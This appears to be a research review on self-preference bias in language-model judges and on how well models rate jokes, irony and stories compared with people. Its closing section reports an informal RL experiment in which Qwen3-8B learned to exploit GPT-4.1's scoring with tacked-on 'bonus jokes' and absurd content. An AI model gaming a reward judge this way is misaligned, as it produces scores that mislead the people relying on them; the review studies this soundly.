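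On open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, and other models' inferior answers about 32.7%. Only the 4.9-point difference can count as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, controlling for how models rated others' inferior answers removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

About half of Roytburg and colleagues' results remained statistically significant, and some were large, so they don't conclude that self-preference doesn't exist. Gemma 2 9B still gave its own inferior answers to open-ended requests a 22.9-point advantage. The researchers tested older models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the problem they identified could affect any study that only counts how often a model wrongly chooses its own answer.

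Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. They had two models score answers to 100 general requests, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of ten. Twenty other models then chose between their own answers and equally good ones by rivals. A choice counted only if the model made it again when the order of the answers was swapped. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often each model chose a particular rival's answer over another equally good one.

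LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no difference.

An average over those twenty models would hide most of this variation and be a poor guide to any one chatbot's score for a joke, which could be too high or too low. The experiment's weak point is its definition of equal quality. The two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66, so some choices counted as bias may reflect real differences between the answers.

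Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no detectable preference among models for their own writing. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the machine descriptions, so the results form a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. A well-written set of descriptions raises the values across a row, and a judge's general preference for machine text raises them down a column. Self-preference would raise only the five cells where a model judged its own text.

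Models chose their own descriptions over the human ones barely more often than they chose other models' descriptions over the human ones. For products, the rates were 78.8% and 77.5%. The difference was −1.0 percentage points for research papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three categories it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also tried all 120 ways of pairing the five writers with the five judges, and 17 of them gave a difference at least as large.

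This is stronger than failing to find an effect. Żatuchin estimates that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, though it could easily have missed one of 3. But the experiment covers only choices, not scores, and the newest of its five models came out in 2024. Żatuchin also discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and that the answer to this question affects its business.

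The same test on a smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024) gave a difference of 14.8 points. In that experiment, four models answered questions using either a passage they had found or one that a model had written. A passage by the same model would tend to repeat what that model would have answered, so the models may have preferred passages that agreed with their answers rather than passages they had written.

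All five models in the larger experiment chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Comparing models' ratings with each other won't reveal a preference that all the models share. If every chatbot overrates machine-written jokes by 2 points, the author model and the outside judges will agree, and the measured self-preference will be zero.

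The experiment closest to creative writing also found little self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and did this thirty times. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The judges weren't told which model had made each selection.

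Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Two models, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B, scored their own selections clearly lower than the rest.

Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge. The average self-preference was 0.18 points but fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two neighbouring scores. A judge that gives almost everything a 6 will also give a 6 to its own weak work, which can look like favouritism when other judges score that work much lower. Dropping judges after seeing their scores can be risky, but an analysis that kept all ten and let the effect vary from judge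 to judge found no significant self-preference either.

The models chose ingredients that someone else had already written, so the wording could not identify the author. If a chatbot favours its own jokes because of how they are phrased, this experiment would not detect it.

### Recognition, predictability and style

A model could favour its own unlabelled work because it recognises it. The main evidence is a finding by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that models better at identifying their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. This is only a correlation, and Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, offer another explanation. A model may treat a certain style as good and also write in it, in which case it would prefer its own summaries without recognising them.

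When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, the preference reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles a 49% chance of winning, and other models' inferior summaries about 67%. That result comes from only 59 summaries. Żatuchin also cites two studies that found no consistent ability among models to recognise their own text.

A short joke contains little that a model could recognise as its own. The scarecrow pun, for example, is old and widely repeated, and many chatbots could produce it word for word.

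However, the joke is highly predictable to a language model, and predictability is the second proposed cause. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words of a text. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it chose each word from its own probabilities. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that model judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text than people did, whoever had written it. On this account, models favor their own work because they favor familiar text.

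That preference would be a problem in a judge of jokes, since a punchline usually needs some surprise. It could lead a chatbot to give the scarecrow joke a high score and a low one to an original joke that an audience would like better. This is a guess, because Wataoka and colleagues' finding comes from text other than humour.

Chae and colleagues see their story experiment as evidence against this explanation. The models picked story ingredients distinctively enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet it didn't favour them. But familiar ingredients don't necessarily come in familiar wording, so predictable wording could still matter.

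Chen and colleagues tested the third proposed cause, a shared style, by having another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, while keeping the content. When both answers were in the attractive style, the excess preference for a model's own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

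This suggests that wording causes much of the preference, but it doesn't show that style is the reason. Rewriting an answer also makes it harder to recognise and changes how predictable it is, so a drop fits all three explanations.

Results for related models fit an explanation based on style or predictability better than one based on a model recognising its own text. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Żatuchin tested whether models favour others from the same family, such as two sizes of Llama, and never let a judge score its own output. He reports that the judges favoured their relatives by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A model can't recognise a relative's text as its own, but the two may share training data and habits of phrasing. Chen and colleagues likewise found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both.

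### When the model is told whose work it is

All the evidence so far comes from work with no author named, but in a chat, the user often says whose joke it is, as in "how funny is your joke?"

Chae and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of label in a second experiment. They matched each judge's own selections of story ingredients with other models' selections that the judge had scored about the same. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

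Judges gave higher scores when the label said "your own", regardless of the real author. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave their own selections an average of 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91 with that label, compared with 4.50 and 4.48 with the other label. The "your own" label raised scores most for originality and for how well the ingredients depended on one another, by more than half a point each. It raised coherence scores by about 0.3.

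Most of the gap came from lower scores for work labeled "another language model". Compared with the earlier unlabeled scores, that label lowered scores by about 0.28 points on average, while "your own selection" raised them by about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave higher scores to work labeled as their own without reliably lowering scores for work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for the other model's work without reliably raising scores for its own. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average increase for "your own" would be only about 0.2 points. A chatbot that treated jokes the same way would rate the scarecrow joke very slightly higher if the user said it was the chatbot's own, and would lower its rating by a little more than that if the user said it came from another chatbot.

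The researchers repeated the test with full-length research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered scores for feasibility.

A label such as "your own" works without naming the model. Lehr and colleagues studied what happens when a model's identity changes. They gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. In its public chat app, GPT-4o answered in its own favour 90% to 98% of the time. Through the API, without OpenAI's hidden instructions, it did so only 51% to 53% of the time, which is about chance.

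The missing instructions appeared to be the reason. Without them, GPT-4o had no stable identity, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it said Claude 2.0. The preference returned when they told the model it was ChatGPT, and almost completely reversed when they told it it was Gemini, so that it paired good words with Gemini and bad ones with GPT.

Telling a model which model it was also affected its ratings, though much less. In one test, GPT-4o used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate a job candidate who had praised either GPT or Gemini. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it gave the candidate who praised GPT 5.05 and the one who praised Gemini 5.12. Across 24 such tests, involving job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, the models significantly favoured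 the option linked to their assigned identity in 20. The differences were often below a quarter of a point, and telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced them.

These tests show that a model's preference can depend on the identity it has been given, even a false one. Chat apps normally give the model an identity in their hidden instructions, while many experiments don't. The tests used names and products, so they don't show that a model would overrate its own joke.

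This may help explain a result that seems to contradict Chae and colleagues. When Ansari and colleagues put the real model names on the medical answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A name only works like "your own answer" if the model can connect that name with itself. Seeing names may also lead a judge to rate a well-known rival more highly because of its reputation. Neither study tested either explanation, and the studies also differed in their tasks and in whether the judges scored or ranked.

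There is some evidence that models rate a text more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation. This situation arises when a user asks for the scarecrow joke and then types "how funny is that, out of ten?", even if the user never says "your joke". Pasting the joke into a new conversation removes that context.

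## Do higher scores go to funnier or better work?

Checking whether a chatbot gives funnier jokes higher scores requires comparing its scores with people's reactions, and people often disagree. No judge can agree with all of them, so a fair test first measures how much people agree with one another.

### How far people agree

In *JEST* (2026), Toplyn and Amir had seven professional joke writers rate 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). The writers had more than 120 years' combined experience writing jokes for American television. Each text was an everyday remark followed by a reply, usually a joke. Toplyn and Amir asked the writers to judge how a typical American audience would react, rather than how funny they found the texts themselves, which should have reduced the effect of personal taste.

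Even so, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.40, and all seven writers gave the same rating to just 20% of the texts. They disagreed partly because some were more generous than others. The two strictest writers averaged 0.35 and 0.51, while the most lenient averaged 1.74. But the writers also ranked the texts differently. Rank correlations between pairs of writers ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 and averaged 0.50.

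The average of several people's ratings is more reliable than one person's. If a single writer's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, the standard formula for averaging gives seven writers together a reliability of (7 × 0.40) / (1 + 6 × 0.40) = 0.82, the same figure Toplyn and Amir report. A chatbot's scores could therefore match a panel's average closely even when its members disagree, and a low match with an average is harder to attribute to unreliable human ratings than a low match with one person.

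People also agree only moderately about creativity in general. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, sorted film plots, solutions to practical problems, and research papers into creative and uncreative sets. As a check, graduate students picked the more creative example from pairs with one from each set. They picked the one from the creative set 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

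### Scores for replies in a comedy game

Researchers have been asking whether models can judge jokes since GPT-4 came out, as in Góes and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Is GPT-4 Good Enough to Evaluate Jokes?* *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, the study of the Japanese game Oogiri, gives one of the more detailed answers because its three models scored their own jokes as well as people's.

The researchers took 200 topics from two Oogiri websites where players vote for the funniest replies. For each topic, they collected the reply with the most votes, one with an average number of votes, and the one with the fewest. They added a joke from each of the three models, a deliberately serious reply from GPT-4.1, and an irrelevant reply (the top-voted reply to a different topic). Four Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4, and the models rated the same replies with the same instructions.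 The table shows the average ratings for overall funniness.

| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Irrelevant | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1's joke | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
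| Gemini's joke | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Claude's joke | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

The human raters largely agreed with the websites' voters, scoring the most popular replies 1.33 points higher than the least popular ones. The models gave the two sets of replies nearly the same scores, with a gap of 0.25 points for Claude, 0.18 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for Gemini.

Across all the replies, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. Disagreement among the human raters probably doesn't explain correlations this low. If the four raters agreed only as well as the American joke writers did, their average would have a reliability of about 0.73. The scores of a judge that knew exactly how funny people in general found each reply would then have a correlation of about 0.85 with that average, the square root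 of 0.73.

People gave irrelevant replies the lowest ratings of all, but Gemini rated them almost as highly as the best human replies. On the topics without pictures, it rated them slightly higher. Claude did better on those topics, rating them almost a point below the best human replies.

The irrelevant replies were good jokes that didn't fit the topic, so a model that ignored the topic might still have rated them as funny. But the models also misjudged relevance. On the same scale from 0 to 4, people gave the irrelevant replies 0.94 for relevance, while Claude gave them 2.46, GPT-4.1 2.62 and Gemini 3.20. A chatbot might similarly give a high score to a joke whose punchline has nothing to do with its set-up.

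The researchers suggest that training models to be cooperative and positive makes them reluctant to give bad marks. That can't be the whole explanation, because all three models gave low marks to the serious replies. They had much more trouble recognising failed jokes than replies that weren't meant to be funny.

The correlations within each kind of reply show the same thing. The models' scores had rank correlations with people's of 0.43 to 0.48 among the serious replies, but only −0.04 to 0.06 among the most popular human replies. So the overall correlations of about 0.2 come largely from telling different kinds of reply apart, and hardly at all from predicting which of two good jokes people would prefer.

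A chatbot user who asks for ten jokes and wants the best one needs exactly that second ability. The study includes a direct test of it, since each model scored its own jokes. The rank correlation between those self-ratings and the human ratings was −0.07 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for Gemini and 0.15 for Claude. Only Claude's was distinguishable from zero. People's ratings of GPT-4.1's jokes varied about as much as their ratings of the most popular human replies, so the jokes don't seem to have been unusually alike in quality. (Some of that variation is disagreement among the raters, which also pulls the correlations towards zero.)

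The models also rated their own jokes too highly. People rated all three models' jokes below the average human reply, but GPT-4.1 and Claude scored their own above the most popular human replies, and Gemini scored its own about level with them. The models overrated one another's jokes just as much, so the bias was more towards machine-written jokes in general than towards their own.

The models did better at comparing whole batches of jokes. All three judges ranked Gemini's jokes first on average, GPT-4.1's second and Claude's third, and so did people. But there are only six ways to rank three models, and the judges' average scores for the three were very close (Claude put its own jokes 0.015 points behind GPT-4.1's). Still, scores could help show which chatbot is funnier even if they barely help identify its funniest jokes, because averaging over many jokes removes much of the error in individual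 scores.

### Choosing the same card as a person

In the Cards Against Humanity experiment, models chose the funniest of ten punchlines instead of scoring them. Fettach and colleagues compared each model's choice with that of a person who had played the same round. The five models matched the person between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choices. Claude Opus 4.5 matched most often, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched least often.

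Picking the punchline that players had chosen most often in the past, whatever the prompt, matched players' choices better than any of the language models did. Fettach and colleagues worked out how often players had chosen each punchline in 84,110 other rounds, then always picked the one with the best record. This matched the player's choice 19.1% of the time. A more elaborate statistical model that took the prompt into account reached only 19.8%. The comparison was uneven, because both methods had learned from players' choices, which the language models had not been shown.

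The best possible result in this game is probably far below 100%. Suppose 30% of players would choose the most popular punchline in a given round. A judge who always picked that punchline would match a player's choice only 30% of the time. The real figure is unknown because the data contain just one player's choice for each round, so an 18% match could be poor or could be most of what anyone could achieve.

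The models agreed with one another more than with people. Two models chose the same punchline 21% to 45% of the time, depending on the pair. Fettach and colleagues compared choices made from differently shuffled hands, so a shared bias toward a certain position in the list can't explain this agreement. They conclude that the models have partly converged on a sense of humour that people don't share.

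The subjects of the chosen punchlines give some idea of that sense of humour. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok chose punchlines with bodily humour 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for people, and they also chose more sexual punchlines than people did. GPT-5.2 chose fewer sexual punchlines than people did and more about miscellaneous objects. All five models chose punchlines about politics and society 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 14% for people, and punchlines about identity 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 10%. Safety training may have made them less likely to choose these subjects, although the prompt gave them permission to be politically incorrect.

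Models and people are not fully comparable here. Two models might agree more than two players would, because each model has learned from the writing of many people, while a player's choice reflects one person's taste and mood. Whatever the cause of the models' agreement, an audience may well prefer a different joke even when three chatbots all pick the same one.

The models might also share the taste of a particular group of players, which an average over all players would hide. Fettach and colleagues looked for this among 824 players, using details such as gender, politics and country. They found no sign of large differences, but they had too few players to detect small ones.

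### Evidence that models can rate jokes well

Model judges look much better in the JEST study. Toplyn and Amir used the ratings of three of their seven joke writers as the standard. They chose the three who had spread their ratings most evenly from 0 to 3. These three also agreed with one another unusually well, with an alpha of 0.68. In March 2026, seven OpenAI models rated the same 80 texts without seeing any examples or advice about humour.

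The main measure was weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights disagreements by the squared difference between scores. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 0.74, followed by GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 at 0.73. Toplyn and Amir follow a widely used convention in calling anything above 0.60 substantial agreement. The rank correlation between GPT-5.1's ratings and the standard was 0.78, far higher than any figure in the Oogiri study.

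Another expert would do about as well. The average rank correlation between the three writers was 0.72. A fourth writer who agreed with each of them as closely as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of about 0.80 with their average.

Smaller models did worse, with a weighted kappa of 0.58 for GPT-5-mini and 0.29 for GPT-5-nano. But GPT-5-mini's rank correlation was 0.73, so it ordered the texts nearly as well as the larger models did and was further off mainly in the level of its scores. GPT-5-pro, a more powerful model, got 0.66, and Toplyn and Amir wonder whether it overthinks jokes. With only 80 texts, the difference between 0.66 and 0.74 could easily be chance.

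These results are less impressive than they look because of how the texts were chosen. About a quarter of the texts were not jokes. One begins with the remark that parents want healthier food in school cafeterias, and the reply just agrees that this makes sense. ChatGPT wrote these replies as ordinary continuations, while Witscript, a specialised joke-writing program, wrote the jokes. Toplyn and Amir then picked 80 texts that they expected the experts' ratings to divide evenly among the four possible scores.

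A judge could do very well on this test without being able to tell a good joke from a weak one. For example, it could give a 0 to every text that the experts rated 0 and a 2 to everything else. The experts gave roughly 25% 0s, 20% 1s, 20% 2s and 35% 3s, so this judge would be wrong by one point on 55% of the texts and exactly right on the rest. Its average squared error would be 0.55, compared with 2.2 if it assigned the same scores at random. Its weighted kappa would therefore be 1 − 0.55 / 2.2 = 0.75 and its rank correlation would be 0.78, which are almost exactly GPT-5.1's results.

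GPT-5.1 probably didn't spot every 0, so it must have made up for its mistakes by putting some of the jokes in the right order. But the overall figures can't show how well it ordered them, and neither can the experts' agreement with one another, which the non-jokes would also have raised. A correlation for the jokes alone would be more informative. In the Oogiri study, correlations within one kind of reply were close to zero, even though the same models could recognise serious replies.

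Other differences between the two studies could explain part of the gap. The OpenAI models in the JEST study were newer, and its jokes were in English and didn't depend on a picture. The models' scores were judged against joke writers' predictions of how a broad American audience would react. A model trained on a great deal of American writing may be better at predicting that than at guessing what four Japanese speakers will enjoy. Toplyn and Amir considered testing the jokes on live audiences but found it impractical, so they relied on these experts' predictions.

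Training a model on people's preferences might improve its ratings more than switching to a newer model would. Much of the research on this uses readers' ratings of captions from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon contest. Fettach and colleagues cite a study of 250 million of these ratings by Zhang and colleagues, which found consistent differences between models' rankings and people's. They also cite a 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues, whose title claims "expert-level humor ranking" after a small amount of training on human judgments. If that claim holds up, models may rank jokes poorly because they haven't learned a particular audience's taste, rather than because they lack the ability. A model trained on the taste of *New Yorker* readers might still be poor at predicting what other people find funny.

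### Rating its own irony

A model may also do better if the question is more specific than "how funny is this?" Veale studied this in *Me, Myself and Irony* (2025) by having GPT-4o mini rate its own comparisons of the form "X is the Y of Z", such as "Lady Gaga is the Jane Austen of understatement". The model wrote 1,000 with a neutral prompt and another 1,000 with a prompt that asked for irony and explained what that meant. It then rated each from 0 to 100 for several qualities, always in a new context and with only a number as its answer.

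Veale used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the ratings separated the ironic set from the neutral one. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen comparison from the ironic set has a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the neutral set, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the sets perfectly. For example, if the ironic set had scores of 45 and 9 and the neutral set had scores of 20 and 5, the ironic comparison would score higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC would be 0.75.

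GPT-4o mini's ratings of how ironic its comparisons were had an AUC of 0.58, barely better than guessing (0.5), even though it had written the ironic comparisons on request.

Its other ratings contained more information. Veale treats irony as praise that nobody is meant to believe, an idea that psychologists call pragmatic insincerity. An ironic comparison should therefore sound positive and be hard to believe, so he combined those two ratings:

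pragmatic insincerity = positivity × (100 − believability) / 100

GPT-4o mini gave the Lady Gaga comparison 50 for positivity and 10 for believability. The comparison's score is 50 × (100 − 10) / 100 = 45. The table shows the same calculation for three more comparisons.

| Comparison | Positivity | Believability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lady Gaga is the Jane Austen of understatement | 50 | 10 | 45 |
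| Tim Cook is the Alfred Pennyworth of Apple | 80 | 75 | 20 |
| Elon Musk is the Tony Stark of real-world innovation | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Conor McGregor is the Mother Teresa of sportsmanship | 10 | 10 | 9 |

This score had an AUC of 0.81, compared with only about 0.70 for positivity or believability alone. The typical ratings show why combining the two helped. In the ironic set, the median ratings were 70 for positivity and 20 for believability, which give a score of 56. In the neutral set, the medians were 85 and 80, which give a score of 17.

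The last row of the table shows a weakness in the formula. Calling a notoriously unsporting fighter the Mother Teresa of sportsmanship is plainly ironic, but it gets the same score as the sincere compliment to Elon Musk. GPT-4o mini rated the comparison as negative, based on its intended meaning, which made the score low. The formula works best when the model rates the literal praise as positive but also as unbelievable.

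The 0.81 also measures only how well the ratings identify which prompt produced each comparison. It doesn't measure agreement with people, because nobody rated the comparisons for irony. All four comparisons in the table, including the one about Elon Musk, came from the prompt that asked for irony. A good judge of irony would give the Musk comparison a low score, and the AUC would count this as a mistake. The result for the direct question may therefore slightly understate how well GPT-4o mini judges irony. That question also left out the original prompt's explanation of "ironic". People use the word for everything from sarcasm to bad luck, and "funny" is at least as vague.

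Specific questions didn't always work, either. In another test, GPT-4o mini summarized what each comparison implied, first literally and then ironically, and rated how positive each summary was. For example, the literal summary of "Donald Trump is the Albert Einstein of diplomacy" placed him among influential figures and scored 95, while the ironic summary placed him among inept diplomats and scored 10. The average drop was 15 points for the ironic comparisons and 18.5 for the neutral ones, though the ironic ones should have dropped more.

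Veale nevertheless proposes using the ratings as a filter. A comparison passes if it has high positivity, low believability and a large drop between the two readings. About 5% of GPT-4o mini's ironic comparisons passed, compared with nearly 11% of a collection that people had written on the web. When other models wrote and rated their own comparisons, the pass rate ranged from 5% for Qwen2.5-72B to 19.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Veale takes this as a sign that Llama is better at irony, but because Llama rated its own comparisons, it may just have given ratings that fit the filter more often. Human ratings of the comparisons that passed would show whether the filter picks out good irony.

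### Stories

Model judges have similar problems with stories. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and a large open model rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written them. The table shows the average ratings, out of 5, for some of these qualities.

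| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: machine stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers found the two groups of stories about equal. They rated the machine-written ones higher on elaboration and authenticity, and the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. The model judge rated the machine-written stories higher on all eleven qualities, and every difference was statistically significant.

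The judge may have been partly right to prefer the machine-written stories, since readers' average ratings also slightly favored them on ten of the eleven qualities. The bigger problem is that it gave all 100 of those stories full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, while readers thought some were better than others. A user could not use the judge's scores to pick the most creative of the 100.

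The judge's scores for the human stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues could compare them with readers' ratings. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.23 for creativity. If there were no ties, the judge and the readers would have put about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. The highest tau was 0.31, for elaboration, which is probably the easiest quality to see because it depends on length and detail. For surprise, tau was 0.01, so the judge's scores were almost unrelated to how surprising readers found the stories.

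The judge also seems to have rated creativity by different criteria than readers did. Readers gave high marks for creativity to stories that they also found novel, original and surprising. The judge's marks for creativity were most closely related to its marks for elaboration and had no relation to its marks for surprise.

Tutone and colleagues found that the judge tended to give higher marks for novelty and originality to stories that were more predictable to it, as measured by lower perplexity. This fits the earlier suggestion that models favour text that is familiar to them. But readers also slightly preferred more predictable stories, perhaps because they are easier to read, so the judge's marks may reflect a human preference in exaggerated form.

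These results come from a single judge. Lu and colleagues found the opposite preference with their model judge, which gave film plots and other narratives an average of 2.69 out of 5 when people wrote them and 2.02 when models did. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen human narrative would score higher than a machine one about 76% of the time. That is close to the 73% their graduate students reached across all three kinds of material.

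Much of the difference may come from the texts. Lu and colleagues used the plots of actual films, and earlier research had found the machine-written plots less varied and badly paced. Tutone and colleagues used amateur stories and much newer models, and their readers saw little difference between the human and machine-written stories. A judge that gives higher scores to polished, detailed writing could rate the human texts higher in the first study and the machine-written texts higher in the second.

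The prompts differed as well. Lu and colleagues tried many versions and reported results from the best one, which had the judge reason step by step and score each plot separately for setting, logic, development and originality. Choosing a version after seeing the results makes a judge look better than it would on new material. The judge was also unreliable with this prompt, with only 40% consistency when it judged the same item three times.

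The same approach did less well outside fiction. By the same rough calculation, unconventional solutions to practical problems scored higher than conventional ones about 62% of the time. Research papers accepted by a conference scored higher than rejected ones about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues had matched the papers for soundness and presentation, so they differed mainly in how much they contributed.

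## What goes wrong when these scores pick winners or train models?

A wrong score does no harm if a user reads the scarecrow joke, laughs, and then sees that the chatbot gave it only a 4. It matters more when the score determines which joke the user sees, which prompt a researcher keeps, or which habits a model learns in training.

### Choosing the best of ten jokes

Suppose a chatbot writes ten jokes, scores them, and shows the user only the top-scoring one. The benefit depends on the correlation, r, between the scores and how funny the intended audience finds the jokes. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a joke that scores z standard deviations above average is, on average, r × z standard deviations funnier than average. The highest of ten scores is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the expected gain is 1.54 × r standard deviations.

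The last column of the table assumes an audience would rate the chatbot's jokes 5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation (r) | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Audience's average rating of the chosen joke |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.22 | 0.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 6.23 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 6.54 |

The table uses 0.22 and 0.8 because they are close to the correlations for GPT-4.1 in the Oogiri study and GPT-5.1 in the JEST study. Both may be too high for choosing among a chatbot's own jokes. The highest correlation for self-ratings in the Oogiri study was 0.15, which gives a gain of only 0.23.

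Good selection would help a lot. In earlier work that Veale describes, a human judge found only 19.3% of a model's jokes to be both new and moderately funny, even after a filter had removed those of unsuitable length. A random pick from such a batch would yield such a joke about one time in five, while a perfect judge choosing from ten would find one 88% of the time, because that is how often the ten would include at least one.

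Writing more jokes doesn't make up for a weak judge. From 1,000 jokes, a judge with a correlation of 0.22 picks one that is only 0.71 standard deviations better than average, while a judge with a correlation of 0.8 picks one that is 0.82 better from only four.

The winning score also exaggerates how good the joke is. If scores and funniness correlate at 0.22, the top joke's score is 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its funniness is only 0.34 above, because the joke ranked first mostly due to error in its score.

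If that error is random, at worst the selection is wasted and the user gets an average joke. Systematic error can do more damage. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's jokes end with an unnecessary second punchline, and the judge always scores these above the rest. About 65% of batches of ten will contain at least one such joke (1 − 0.9^10), so about 65% of the winners will have the extra punchline. If an audience finds it tiresome and the jokes are otherwise equally good, the winners will be worse on average than jokes picked at random.

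Training can make the problem worse. If the chatbot learned to write jokes like the winners, 65% of its next batch would have the extra punchline, as would nearly all the winners chosen from that batch.

### Training a model to amuse GPT-4.1

In 2025, someone posting as agg described trying this kind of training in *Generating the Funniest Joke With RL (According to GPT-4.1)*, a post listed in the *'AI mode collapse' directory* on the writer Gwern's website. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This was one informal experiment, with no panel of people to rate the jokes.

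Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the jokes, and GPT-4.1 scored them. The training method compared several jokes at a time and made Qwen more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. At first, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes.

Agg then gave GPT-4.1 more detailed criteria that also rewarded originality. Scores rose, but the jokes became absurd. Qwen started adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 scored highly. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship tacked on got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, which agg thought too generous.

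For the second run, agg asked for a single humour score that took originality into account. Scores rose again, but never above 9 out of 10. GPT-4.1 seemed to favour jokes about people being scammed by the devil so strongly that agg restarted the training from an earlier saved version of Qwen.

The winner was apparently the rambling joke about a cat and a laser pointer that Claude 3.7 later scored 6 and then 3. It moves from a talking cat to wizardry, a "Realm of Snacks" and mice forming a union, although nobody had asked Qwen for absurdity.

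The scores clearly rose, but agg didn't find the resulting jokes funny. Nobody compared Qwen's jokes from before and after training in a blind test, so the experiment can't show whether they became less funny or just strange in a new way.

Readers tried to fix the scoring prompt, with little success. One suggested that a joke should be all set-up until the last sentence, where a single realisation makes it work. When a commenter gave a similar rule to o4-mini, an OpenAI model, it wrote a joke about someone who spends weeks analysing wheat proteins and yeast, then realises they were looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The commenter couldn't make sense of it, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the most popular joke ever on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly below that joke. The sourdough joke had the required structure, so nothing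 in the rule called for a lower score.

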